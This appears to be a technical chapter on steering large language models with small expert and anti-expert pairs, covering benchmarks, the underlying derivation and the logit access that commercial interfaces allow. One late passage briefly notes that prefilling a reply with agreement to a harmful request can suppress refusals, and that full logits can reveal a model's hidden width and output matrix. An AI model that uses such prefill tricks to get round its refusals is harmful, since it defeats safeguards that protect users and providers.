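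| Small models | Toxicity | Perplexity in toxicity test | Negative prompts continued positively | Positive prompts continued negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0% | 1% |
| Pair, 124 million | 0.302 | 38.2 | 31.6% | 54.8% |
| Pair, 355 million | 0.307 | 32.5 | 33.2% | 59.8% |
| Pair, 774 million | 0.314 | 32.4 | 36.4% | 64.0% |
| Anti-expert only, 774 million | 0.352 | 52.0 | 4.4% | 6.3% |

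The smallest pair reduced toxicity as much as the largest, though the text was less fluent. The largest pair did better when the prompt worked against the steering, by 5 percentage points in one direction and 9 in the other. A developer can therefore start with the smallest model available and move up only if it fails on the hard cases. But the sizes tested differ by a factor of six, so the results are weak evidence about steering a 70B model with a pair a hundred times smaller.

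Removing the expert hurt the results more. Toxicity was still lower than with any earlier method, but the text was less fluent and more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.84 to 0.73. The method could barely turn negative prompts positive. Making complaints less likely doesn't make praise likely, because the model can continue with something neutral. Part of the difference in the sentiment results may come from the steering strength, which was 2 without the expert and 3.2 with it. In the toxicity test it was 2 in both cases.

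In the tests without an expert, the large model took the expert's place. GPT-2 Large and the anti-expert were the same size, so the difference between them reflected only tuning. If the large model is bigger, the difference also reflects size. Tong and colleagues avoid this by using an untuned copy of the small model as the expert. They recommend this setup when the opposite of the unwanted text is hard to define. With three groups and three stereotypes, for example, each group has two possible anti-stereotypes, and choosing between them is subjective.

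### Published models and preference data

A developer can skip data collection by using a published chat model and the untuned model it was made from, as in proxy-tuning. The shift then includes everything that tuning changed, so this works better for reproducing the chat model's general behaviour than for changing one property. The developer also has no control over the training text, and needs the exact untuned version the publisher started from. With a different version, the shift also includes the differences between the two untuned versions.

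Another option is to train the expert on preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This suits qualities such as helpfulness, where comparing two answers is easier than collecting unhelpful text. Because both answers respond to the same question, they differ little in topic, though raters may still favour longer answers or a particular style.

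The mathematics also fits. Training on preferences usually aims for a high reward r while keeping the model close to its untuned version. For an answer y, the ideal result is

P⁺(y) ∝ P⁻(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the untuned model. Taking logarithms, log P⁺(y) − log P⁻(y) equals r(y)/β plus a constant for each question. The shifts added up over a whole answer therefore measure how much raters would like it, to the extent that training reached the ideal. Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning with Llama 2 chat models is already a case of this kind, since reinforcement learning from human feedback produced those models. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, describes two related methods, PAD and GenARM, which guide generation with a trained reward model instead of a pair.

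### Training with the large model in the loop

In ordinary steering, the developer tunes the expert alone and then uses it as part of a sum. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT* (short for Consistent Proxy Tuning), train the expert inside the sum instead. For each training example, the large model, the expert and the untuned small model all read the text. The program combines their logits as

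z⁺ + α(z − z⁻)

and measures the error of this combined prediction. It then adjusts only the expert's weights. At α = 1 this is the usual proxy-tuning sum. (At other values α scales the large model's contribution, unlike the strength in the DExperts formula, which scales the shift.)

The expert starts as a copy of the untuned small model, so at α = 1 the two cancel and the combined prediction initially equals the large model's. Training then corrects the large model's mistakes by changing only the expert's weights. If the large model already assigns high probability to the right answer, the error is small and the expert hardly changes. The method resembles Portable Reward Tuning, but the fixed part of the sum in that method was a small model.

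He and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with a 7B expert on six tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice. Average accuracy was 54.9% for the untuned 13B model, 70.6% with plain proxy-tuning, 73.0% with Consistent Proxy Tuning and 76.5% with LoRA on the 13B model. Plain proxy-tuning therefore recovered 73% of LoRA's gain, while Consistent Proxy Tuning, which trains the small model inside the sum, recovered 84%. But the tuned 7B model alone also scored 70.6%, so plain proxy-tuning was no better on average than using the 7B model by itself. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, plain proxy-tuning lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 53.9% to 50.2%, while Consistent Proxy Tuning raised it to 55.9%.

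α should be about the same in use as in training. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 57% when α was 1.2 in both, but 32% when it was 0.2 in training and 2 in use.

The disadvantage is that the large model has to process the training text. By the operation counts in the previous section, training a 7B expert to steer a 70B model this way takes 196 billion operations per token: 140 billion for the large model, 14 billion for the untuned small model and 42 billion for tuning the expert. LoRA takes 280 billion. This method needs less total computation than LoRA until the system has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, compared with 8.5 times for plain steering. The developer can store the frozen models' logits and reuse them in later training passes. The expert may also work less well with another large model, since it learns to correct a specific one.

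Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, run the large model on only about 1.5% of the training examples. Their program picks examples that differ from one another, judging by the text and by the untuned small model's predictions, and records the large model's logits for them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between known points and estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the logits for the rest. If the uncertainty is too high, the program runs the large model after all. Xie and colleagues report these average accuracies (in %) on eleven classification and multiple-choice tasks:

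| Large model and expert | Large model, untuned | Small model alone, fully tuned | Plain proxy-tuning | Consistent Proxy Tuning | With predicted logits | Large model, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B and 7B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.2 and v0.1 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B and 8B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
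| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B and 14B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 94.1 |

Plain proxy-tuning did worse than the fully tuned small model in all four cases, and for Qwen3 it also did worse than the untuned large model. Consistent Proxy Tuning, which trains the small model inside the sum, recovered most of the loss, but it beat the fully tuned small model by only one or two points, and for the Mistral pair it did worse. For tasks like these, many developers would do better to tune the small model and run it alone.

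The predicted logits may also help for reasons other than the large model's knowledge. On one task, accuracy held up when the Gaussian process was fitted to the large model's answers on only two of the 8,551 training examples. Two answers can't convey much about individual examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the rough predictions capture general patterns and that their noise makes the expert more robust. The predictions may also mainly correct a general leaning towards one label.

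### Making the contrast with context

A developer can also make a pair without training, by running one small model twice with different context. *CoSteer* (2026) does this to personalise text. A small model on the user's device processes the request once with the user's profile or earlier writing and once without. The difference between the two sets of log-probabilities is the shift that steers a large model in the cloud. The cloud service receives the request and the tokens chosen so far, but never the private context. When the user's information changes, the shift changes too, without further tuning.

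*CoSteer* applies the shift in several small rounds and limits how far the result moves from the large model's prediction. With a single round, it reduces to the usual formula with strength β/(λ + 1/η), where β is the weight on the shift, λ penalises distance from the large model and η is the step size.

In a test of personal writing, GPT-4o scored how well the text suited the user. Qwen2.5 7B without the context and the 1.5B model with it both scored 7.63. Steering the 7B model with the 1.5B model raised its score to 8.50, while giving the 7B model the context directly instead raised it to 8.60. Plain prompting is therefore simpler and usually at least as good when the large model can be given the context, so the main reason for this kind of steering is privacy.

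*CoSteer* also includes a comparison with proxy-tuning, using the same two Qwen models and experts tuned on personal data. The metric is METEOR, which scores a text against a reference written by the user.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model without context | 25.6 | 17.7 | 21.5 |
| Tuned 1.5B model alone | 27.0 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Proxy-tuning | 26.0 | 16.8 | 21.4 |
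| CoSteer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |

Context worked better than tuning here, but a very small model can limit the benefit. When a 0.6B model steered Qwen3 32B, scores for following stated preferences such as "creative" or "concise" hardly changed. Poor context is analogous to poor training text. *CoSteer* still beat its baselines when a weaker search tool chose from the user's earlier writing, and its results got worse but did not collapse when the context was completely irrelevant.

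Trache gave Llama 3.1 8B one context describing a respectful assistant and another describing a hostile one, and used the difference to steer the same model towards the toxicity scores of answers that users had accepted. At a strength of 2.2, the average distance from those scores fell by 12.7% with both contexts and by 9.6% with only the hostile one, so a positive example helped here too. At a strength of 0.25, the distance grew in both setups. Trache suggests that weak steering could not overcome the model's usual preferences, which would explain why the distance did not fall but not why it grew. The method avoids training, but it has to run the full 8B model three times per token.

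*EMO* (2026) contrasts an improved prompt with its previous version, again within one model. The paper warns that moving away from the old prediction does not guarantee moving towards the desired one, which applies to any contrasted pair.

### How bad data shows in the output

If steered text drifts towards the subject of the training data, the two collections probably don't match, or the anti-expert was never tuned on that kind of text. Repetitive text is more likely to come from leaving out the expert or steering too strongly.

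Biased labels are harder to notice. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or was written by members of racial minorities. If the labels share this bias, the anti-expert will learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity, and the steered model may avoid mentioning the group at all. The model's toxicity score would still look excellent, particularly if the classifier used to score it has the same bias.

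Too little training, or a small model that lacks the necessary knowledge, can produce scattered errors. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on secure programming, explains that the difference between two models shows how strongly one favours a token relative to the other, but not whether that model is confident in its prediction. Suppose the expert gives a rare surname a probability of 0.002 and the anti-expert gives it 0.0005. Both are close to guessing, yet at strength 1 the formula multiplies the large model's probability for that surname by four.

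A developer can look for all of these problems by inspecting the shift. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The woman worked as a", for which the shift should raise "doctor" and lower "nurse" and "babysitter". Printing the tokens that rise and fall most on a few dozen ordinary prompts takes minutes. If the list is full of film vocabulary, group names or random surnames, the developer should correct the data before adjusting the strength.

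## Combining the predictions and setting the strength

After training the small models, the developer has to decide how to combine the three sets of predictions, which tokens the program may choose from, and how strongly to apply the shift.

### The decoding loop

To write an answer, the program goes through these steps:

1. Put the user's request into the prompt format of each model.
2. Run the large model, the expert and the anti-expert on their prompts plus the answer so far. Each gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
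3. Keep the tokens that are most probable under the large model and set the large model's logits for all others to minus infinity, so that their probability is zero.
4. Add the shift, α(z⁺ − z⁻), to the remaining logits.
5. Turn the sums into probabilities and pick a token, either at random or by taking the most probable one.
6. Append that token to all three texts and return to step 2, until the program picks the token that ends the text or reaches a length limit.

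All three models continue the same answer, but their prompts can differ. Prompts for Llama 2 chat models use special markers around the user's request. In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues put these markers only in the chat expert's prompt and gave the two untuned models plain text. They placed cues such as "Answer:" after the closing marker, so that the expert's reply began with them.

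For TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the expert also got a system prompt asking for honest and safe answers, but the other two models did not. The shift therefore includes the effects of both the prompt and the tuning, so the gains on this benchmark can't be attributed to tuning alone.

The small models should receive everything in the request that matters for the answer. When Liu and colleagues tried DExperts on rewriting sentences, only the large model received the original sentence. The small models received only the part of the new version written so far. Steered towards negative sentiment at a strength of 4, the system turned a sentence about cats playing with yarn into one about cats playing with "rotten cereal". The strength was high, but the small models also could not favour negative words that suited the original.

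Many programs also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before sampling. Values below 1 make the most probable tokens even more likely. The program should divide the whole sum, which keeps the balance between the large model and the shift unchanged. Dividing only the large model's logits by 0.8 weakens the steering, so that an α of 1 has the effect of an α of 0.8.

### Why the sum approximates tuning

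Mitchell and colleagues derive the sum by treating tuning as a compromise between two aims. Let r(y) be a reward that scores an answer y. Training looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises

average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ P⁻)

The average is over answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the untuned model P⁻ and is zero only if the two are the same. As the previous section noted, the best π is

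P⁺(y) = P⁻(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute P⁺ into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ P⁺) for any π. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals P⁺.

The log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model, log(P⁺(y)/P⁻(y)), therefore ranks answers exactly as the reward does. Conversely, any tuned model, however the developer trained it, is the exact optimum for a reward defined as β times this log-ratio. This is why Mitchell and colleagues can apply the method to models that never went through reinforcement learning.

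If the large model is the same as the anti-expert and α is 1, the result is exact but trivial, because P⁻ multiplied by P⁺/P⁻ is P⁺. The formula becomes useful when a larger model P takes the place of the first P⁻:

steered probability of y ∝ P(y) · P⁺(y)/P⁻(y)

This is what the large model would become if tuning taught it the same reward as the small one, with the same β. That assumption can fail. For example, a small model that can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one won't learn to prefer valid proofs, so its shift can't transfer that preference to the large model. Later sections describe experiments that test whether the reward carries over.

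In the derivation, raising the ratio to the power α has the same effect as dividing β by α, so a strength of 2 imitates training with half the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. A strength of 1 leaves the penalty unchanged, which makes it the natural starting value when the anti-expert is untuned. A DExperts pair has no such value, because neither small model is the untuned version of the other. Its ratio measures how much more likely a text is among the wanted examples than among the unwanted ones, and the developer has to find a suitable strength by trial.

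### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation is about whole answers. To apply it exactly, the program would have to add up the products for every possible answer, and there are far too many. Instead, the program scales the probabilities to add up to one at each token, which is a second approximation.

Suppose an answer starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5 under all three models, so that the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 1 for both. After A, the next token is C or D:

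| After A | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ratio P⁺/P⁻ | 2 | 0.33 |
| P times the ratio | 1.8 | 0.033 |

After B, all ratios are 1. The two ways of normalising then give these results:

| | A, then C | A, then D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Steered, normalised at each token | 49% | 1% | 50% |
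| Steered, normalised over whole answers | 64% | 1% | 35% |

The products after A add up to 1.83, and those after B add up to 1. Normalising over whole answers keeps this difference, so the probability of an answer starting with A rises from 50% to 65%. Normalising at each token divides out the 1.83, so the probability stays at 50%.

The two methods differ because the large model and the anti-expert continue A differently. The untuned small model follows A with D more often than with C, so A was no better an opening than B, and tuning didn't change its probability. The large model follows A with C nine times out of ten, so A is a better opening for the large model, but the shift for the first token doesn't reflect this. If the large model had the anti-expert's probabilities after A, the products would be 0.8 and 0.2, their sum would be 1, and the two methods would agree. The methods always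 agree when the two models are identical and α is 1.

The error should matter little for properties that depend on single words, and more when an early choice determines how good the rest of the answer can be.

### Scoring longer stretches

One remedy is to score several tokens at a time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model's probabilities as they are and use the small pair to choose between pieces of text that the large model has written:

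1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Let the large model write K continuations of L tokens for each copy.
3. Score each of the W × K partial answers by adding up log(P⁺/P⁻) over all its tokens.
4. Keep the W with the highest scores and continue from them until all are complete, then return the best one.

Reward models usually score only complete answers, so a search over partial answers normally needs a second model to estimate how each one will turn out. Zhou and colleagues use the small pair for both jobs. In theory, the log-ratio of a partial answer already reflects the expected reward if the tuned model completes it. As the example shows, this estimate is based on the small model's completions and may be wrong for the large model's.

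In the example, chunks of one token would not help, since A and B both score zero. With chunks of two tokens, A–C scores log 2, B scores zero and A–D scores below zero. If the large model writes four answers and the program keeps the best, it keeps A–C 91% of the time. That is well above the 64% given by the formula, so search can also steer too far. Zhou and colleagues warn that more candidates and shorter chunks increase both control and this risk.

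They tested the method with a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on continuing film reviews positively and summarising Reddit posts. They trained the expert with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A separate reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results. The anti-expert had already been fine-tuned on both kinds of answer, so it could already follow the task's format, and the shift mostly reflected the preference.

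Ordinary token-by-token steering at its best strength beat the search on sentiment, but the search did much better on summaries and nearly matched direct tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that replacing "hate" with "love" is enough to change a review's sentiment, while a good summary depends on longer passages. Their tests of chunk length fit this explanation, since short chunks worked best for sentiment and medium ones for summaries.

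The comparison favours the search by giving it more computation than token-by-token steering. With W and K both at 4, the large model writes 16 tokens for each one it keeps, and the small models have to read them all. This takes about 16 times as many operations, though much of the work can run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues also gave 16 candidates to a simpler method, which picks the best complete answer.

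They also steered models that were already good at following instructions, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. A published 7B pair raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models won only about 10%. Token-by-token steering, where they could apply it, gave results mostly between those of the small and large models. This suggests that token-by-token steering makes a strong chat model behave more like a weaker one, while a search can choose only among answers that the strong model would write anyway.

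A trained reward model can also replace the pair. Deng and Raffel (2023) use one to reweight the large model's next-token probabilities, but Mitchell and colleagues note that the pair works better with large vocabularies. A reward model that gives one score per text has to score each candidate token separately, like the classifiers that GeDi replaced. GenARM, which Trache describes, and Portable Reward Tuning avoid this by training a small model to score every possible next token at once. They still normalise at each token, so the error in the example remains.

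### Cutting unlikely tokens

Ratios become unreliable when all the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 under the large model, 0.01 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. None of the models expects it, but its ratio is 1,000. At α = 2 its weight is

0.0001 × 1,000² = 100

If the weights of all other tokens add up to about 1, the program picks this token 99% of the time. At α = 1 its weight is 0.1, so the program still picks it 9% of the time. A single such token can spoil the rest of an answer, because all later tokens continue from it.

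DExperts prevents this by cutting the list of possible tokens before adding the shift. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities under the large model add up to at least 90%. (Another common rule keeps a fixed number of tokens.) DExperts then samples from the steered probabilities without cutting again. The order matters because cutting after adding the shift would keep the token with a weight of 100 and discard nearly everything else.

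A strict cut also prevents steering from introducing tokens that are very unlikely under the large model. In one proxy-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that give the final number after four hash symbols. The steered models followed this format in more than 99.7% of answers, although the hash symbols were extremely unlikely under the untuned large models. A strict cut would have removed these symbols before the shift could raise their probability. The proxy-tuning formula has no cut, so a developer who wants to teach a new format can leave the cut out or make it very loose. A cut does less harm for a property such as sentiment, because the large model's likely tokens usually include suitable words.

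Mitchell and colleagues tested a milder rule. They treat a token's weight in the steered model as the expert's probability multiplied by P/P⁻, the ratio of the large model's probability to the small untuned model's. For tokens outside the expert's most probable set, they replace this ratio with 1, so those tokens keep the expert's probability. At α = 1, the token in the example would get a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1. They tried three sizes of this set on Llama 2 and used GPT-4 to count factual errors and estimate how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

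| Probability covered by the set | Factual errors per answer | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 95% | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 80% | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a mild improvement, but errors fell in only one of the three settings, by about three in 256 answers, and rose in the other two. The table shows no clear benefit at a strength of 1 and doesn't cover strengths of 2 or 3, where extreme ratios do far more damage.

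### How strong the shift should be

These are the strengths used in the main experiments or found to work best:

| Experiment | Strength | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, toxicity | 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 3.2 in either direction | −3.4 to 3.4 |
| Proxy-tuning, chat | 1 | 0.2 to 2.0, on TruthfulQA |
| Zhou and colleagues, sentiment | 4 | 0.25 to 4 |

Values of α aren't comparable across pairs of small models, because α multiplies a shift whose size depends on training. The DExperts sentiment models were trained for only a few updates, so their predictions probably differ little and α has to be large. A published chat model has had much more training, so its predictions already differ a lot from those of its untuned version. A developer who retrains the small models should therefore set α again.

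In DExperts, Liu and colleagues used one expert and anti-expert pair to steer toward either positive or negative sentiment, since a negative α swaps the two models' roles. They measured sentiment and perplexity at many strengths on 1,000 neutral prompts. As the strength increased, the sentiment changed more and the text became less fluent, both smoothly. They chose a strength of 3.2 because beyond it, the sentiment changed less for each further loss of fluency. At 3.2, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%, while perplexity rose from 29 to 46. The toxicity experiment showed a similar trade-off.

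One prompt reads "Trust in automation can only evolve from". At a strength of −2.0, the model continued with a remark that automation can't be trusted once people depend on it. At −3.2, it wrote "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent", which is more negative but no longer fits the prompt well.

Too much strength can also make answers less useful without making them less fluent. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA and measured how many of the steered model's answers were true and how many were informative. Truthfulness kept rising with α, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that some chat tuning helps a model address the question, but too much makes it decline to answer. Declining avoids false statements, so a developer who measured only truthfulness would choose the highest strength. The loss of informativeness was small at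 the usual strength of 1, where the steered 70B model was informative on 92.8% of questions, compared with 93.6% for the untuned model.

Zhou and colleagues got their best sentiment results at the highest strength they tried, so the optimum may be higher. They judged the results by a reward for positive reviews, which doesn't directly measure fluency.

### Blending several experts

A developer can control two properties at once by adding two shifts, as Mitchell and colleagues did with their helpful and harmless 7B experts, both tuned with DPO. With the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert for both, the blended logits are

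z + λ(z_helpful − z⁻) + (1 − λ)(z_harmless − z⁻)

At λ = 1 the system aims only for helpfulness, and at λ = 0 only for harmlessness. The two aims conflict on requests such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Suppose the helpful expert halves the probability of a token that begins a refusal, and the harmless expert makes it eight times as likely. The blend multiplies the large model's probability for that token by

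0.5^λ × 8^(1 − λ)

before normalising. This is 2 at λ = 0.5, about 6 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.9.

Mitchell and colleagues varied λ on prompts from the dataset that supplied the preferences and found a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, both judged by GPT-4. When they steered the 70B model instead of the 7B one, the system was more helpful at any given rate of harmful answers.

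The weights λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, which keeps the total strength at 1. If the developer added both shifts in full, anything the two experts have in common, such as answering questions rather than continuing them, would count twice. Largely unrelated properties may still need separate strengths. Liu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the DExperts formula allows any number of experts and anti-experts, but did not test this. With more shifts, large ratios can multiply, so cutting unlikely tokens becomes more important.

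### Weights that adapt to each input

A fixed α applies the same strength to every request, even if the large model needs no help with some of them. Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, replace it with three weights that depend on the input:

w₁z + w₂z⁺ − w₃z⁻

In a test on image captions, a small network processed the image once and predicted all three weights, which stayed the same for the whole caption. Predicting the weights took about 0.02 seconds, and steering added 0.03 seconds in total to captions that took about one second to write.

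To train the network, Azim and colleagues had each of the three models caption the training images on its own and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions. Each model's target weight was its share of the total score. If the large model scored 0.6, the expert 0.9 and the anti-expert 0.3, the weights would be 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17. This makes sense for the large model and the expert, whose predictions the formula adds, but it is odd for the anti-expert, because the better its captions are, the more strongly the formula subtracts its predictions.

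The predicted weights do vary with the input. On a set of radiology images, the expert's weight clustered around 0.35 for simple images and 0.75 for difficult ones. The following scores are for the same images, with models from the Qwen2.5-VL family:

| Weights | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Standard proxy-tuning | 0.02 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.09 |
| Weights predicted for each image | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement came from finding good fixed weights. Adapting them to each image added 0.02, and scores varied by 0.01 between runs. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of captions, the predicted weights scored 0.79 and the best fixed ones 0.76, but another table in the paper lists 0.76 for the predicted weights too. The evidence for adapting to each input is therefore weak so far, and the results may not hold for text, where one answer can contain both easy and difficult parts. A good fixed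 strength is the better starting point for a developer.

### Choosing α on held-out prompts

To choose a fixed strength, the developer needs prompts that were used neither for tuning nor for the final test. They should resemble real requests and include some that work against the steering, such as complaints if the aim is a friendly tone. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each of their curves, but took them from the same sets they used to report results. This slightly favours their method, though choosing a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

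A first step is to run the three models once over held-out examples of good answers and calculate, for each candidate α, the probability the steered model gives to the actual next tokens. Every α uses the same three sets of logits, so trying twenty values takes hardly longer than trying one. Azim and colleagues used the same measure to optimise the weights for each image from its reference caption, as an upper limit on what adapting the weights could achieve. But the weights from their small network led to higher CIDEr scores, averaging 0.68 against 0.63 across ten models on everyday photographs. The measure can therefore rule out poor strengths, but the final choice has to be based on generated text.

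The developer then generates answers at perhaps five strengths, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and measures both the wanted property and whatever the steering might damage. For a toxicity filter, that means measuring toxicity, fluency and repetition. For a chat model, the developer also measures how often it declines to answer, and for a rewriting tool, whether it keeps the original content. In Liu and colleagues' rewriting test, positive steering at a strength of 2 turned a review that praised a restaurant's food and complained about its staff into "A very nice restaurant". The rewrite drops the complaint, but a sentiment classifier would still rate it as positive, and its perplexity is probably low.

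The small pair's own score is a poor guide for choosing the steering strength α, because stronger steering makes high-scoring text more likely, including text the pair scores highly by mistake. If that score keeps rising with α but ratings from an independent classifier or human readers stop improving, α is too high. When several strengths do about equally well on the wanted property, the lowest is the safest choice because it changes the large model's predictions least.

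## What the large model must expose

Someone who runs the large model on their own hardware can read every score it computes. Someone who reaches it through a company's interface gets only what the company returns. Token-by-token steering needs two things:

- the large model's scores for the possible next tokens, at every step of the answer
- a vocabulary that the large model shares with the small pair

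Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant that the softmax removes. Getting scores at every step is the harder requirement, because after the program picks a token, it has to add that token to the answer and get the large model's scores for the next one. If an interface returns probabilities but can't continue a partial answer, the program can steer only the first token.

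### Steering from a partial list

The large model need not expose scores for its whole vocabulary. In 2021, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned the log-probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3 Ada with their toxic and non-toxic GPT-2 Large models, adding the shift to those 100 log-probabilities and sampling only from those tokens. The average maximum toxicity over 25 continuations fell from 0.525 to 0.293, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%. The same pair had brought GPT-2 Large down to 0.314 and 13%, so the missing scores did not visibly weaken detoxification. Liu and colleagues reported no fluency figures for GPT-3.

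A list of 100 tokens was enough for DExperts because it discards unlikely tokens before adding the shift. A short list is a bigger problem when the expert has to introduce something the large model would hardly ever write, such as the four hash symbols that marked the final answer in the proxy-tuning experiments. If a token isn't on the list, the program has no score to add the shift to.

### GPT-3.5 and recent news

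By the time of the proxy-tuning experiments, the interface for GPT-3.5 returned only the top five tokens. It also began a new reply with every request, so Liu and colleagues could not have the model continue a partly written answer. They therefore tested multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter from A to D.

Liu and colleagues wanted to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They used 3,531 questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023, taken from RealtimeQA, a collection based on news sites. They retrieved ten articles per question through Google and continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on them. The resulting model was the expert, and the original Llama 2 7B was the anti-expert. The program added the shift to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters and chose the letter with the highest total. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have different vocabularies,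 but only the four letters had to match here.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 28.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned on the articles | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, steered | 56.5% |

The gain of about 80 correct answers is statistically significant, and it is interesting that two much weaker models could improve GPT-3.5 at all. But the test favored the method. Liu and colleagues call the expert an "oracle" because they used the test questions to choose its training articles. They did this to avoid the computation needed to train on a general collection of recent web pages. A developer who can find ten relevant articles for a question can also put them in GPT-3.5's prompt, and the experiment did not compare the method with this alternative.

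### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI still lets developers request the log-probability of each token in the visible reply, along with the most likely alternatives at each position. The limit is 20 alternatives, according to Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a copy of OpenAI's specification, compared with five in the GPT-3.5 experiment and 100 in 2021. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the company's own reference page, warns that support for settings differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models".

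Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible reply, and the log-probabilities cover only the reply. Even with full scores for the reply, a pair of small models could not influence the reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI's interface can also do part of the steering sum, because it lets a developer attach a number to chosen tokens and adds that number to their logits before sampling. For a one-token answer, the developer could run the small pair locally, send the shifts for A, B, C and D as four numbers, and get an answer from the steered distribution without seeing any probabilities. This is much cruder for longer answers, because the numbers stay fixed for the whole reply while the small pair's shift changes with every token.

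Ordinary token-by-token steering is impossible with recent Claude models, whatever else their interface returns, because they no longer continue a reply that the user has begun. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which was online in 2025, explains how to do this with earlier models. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, a software maker that had to work around the change in its product. The restriction also applies through other companies' cloud services. A developer's post on Qiita quotes Anthropic's migration guide, which says that such requests return an error and recommends instructions or structured output formats instead.

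If a developer pasted the unfinished answer into the user's message and asked the model to carry on, the model would be replying to a request about a text instead of continuing its own, so it might comment on the text or start again. Its scores would not be the ones the formula requires.

Outsiders can therefore use this method to steer closed models only in some cases. It works for choices that fit into one token, such as classification and multiple choice, on models that still return probabilities or accept token biases. For free-form answers, it fails on recent Claude models, and on OpenAI's chat models it depends on a feature that GPT-3.5's interface already lacked. These limits don't apply to models with published weights, because whoever runs them can read every logit.

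If an interface returns only text, the small pair can still pick the best of several complete answers. The vocabularies can differ because each small model applies its own tokenizer to the finished text. Zhou and colleagues' chunk-by-chunk search doesn't need probabilities or a shared vocabulary either, but the interface must allow the large model to continue a partial answer.

Providers probably restrict these outputs to prevent copying and misuse. Probabilities reveal much more per request than text does, which helps a competitor train an imitation. Full logits can even reveal part of the model itself. In most language models the logits are the product of a fixed matrix W and a list of a few thousand numbers, h, that summarises the text so far:

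z = Wh

The lists of logits vary in only as many independent ways as h has numbers, however many prompts an outsider tries. With enough of these lists, the outsider can therefore work out the model's internal width and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix W. If users can also supply a partial answer, they can begin the reply with an agreement to a harmful request, which makes a refusal less likely. Liu and colleagues nevertheless urged companies to share output probabilities, so that users could adapt a model while its weights stayed private.

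### The number of calls

Even a perfectly open interface would make steering expensive if every token took a separate call. Take a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300. Each call sends the prompt and the answer so far, so the provider processes

300 × 500 + (0 + 1 + … + 299) = 194,850

input tokens, almost 400 times the length of the prompt. Caching reduces the price of repeated text, but 300 calls also mean 300 network delays. CoSteer's split between a private device and a cloud model has the same dependence on scores from the cloud at every token.

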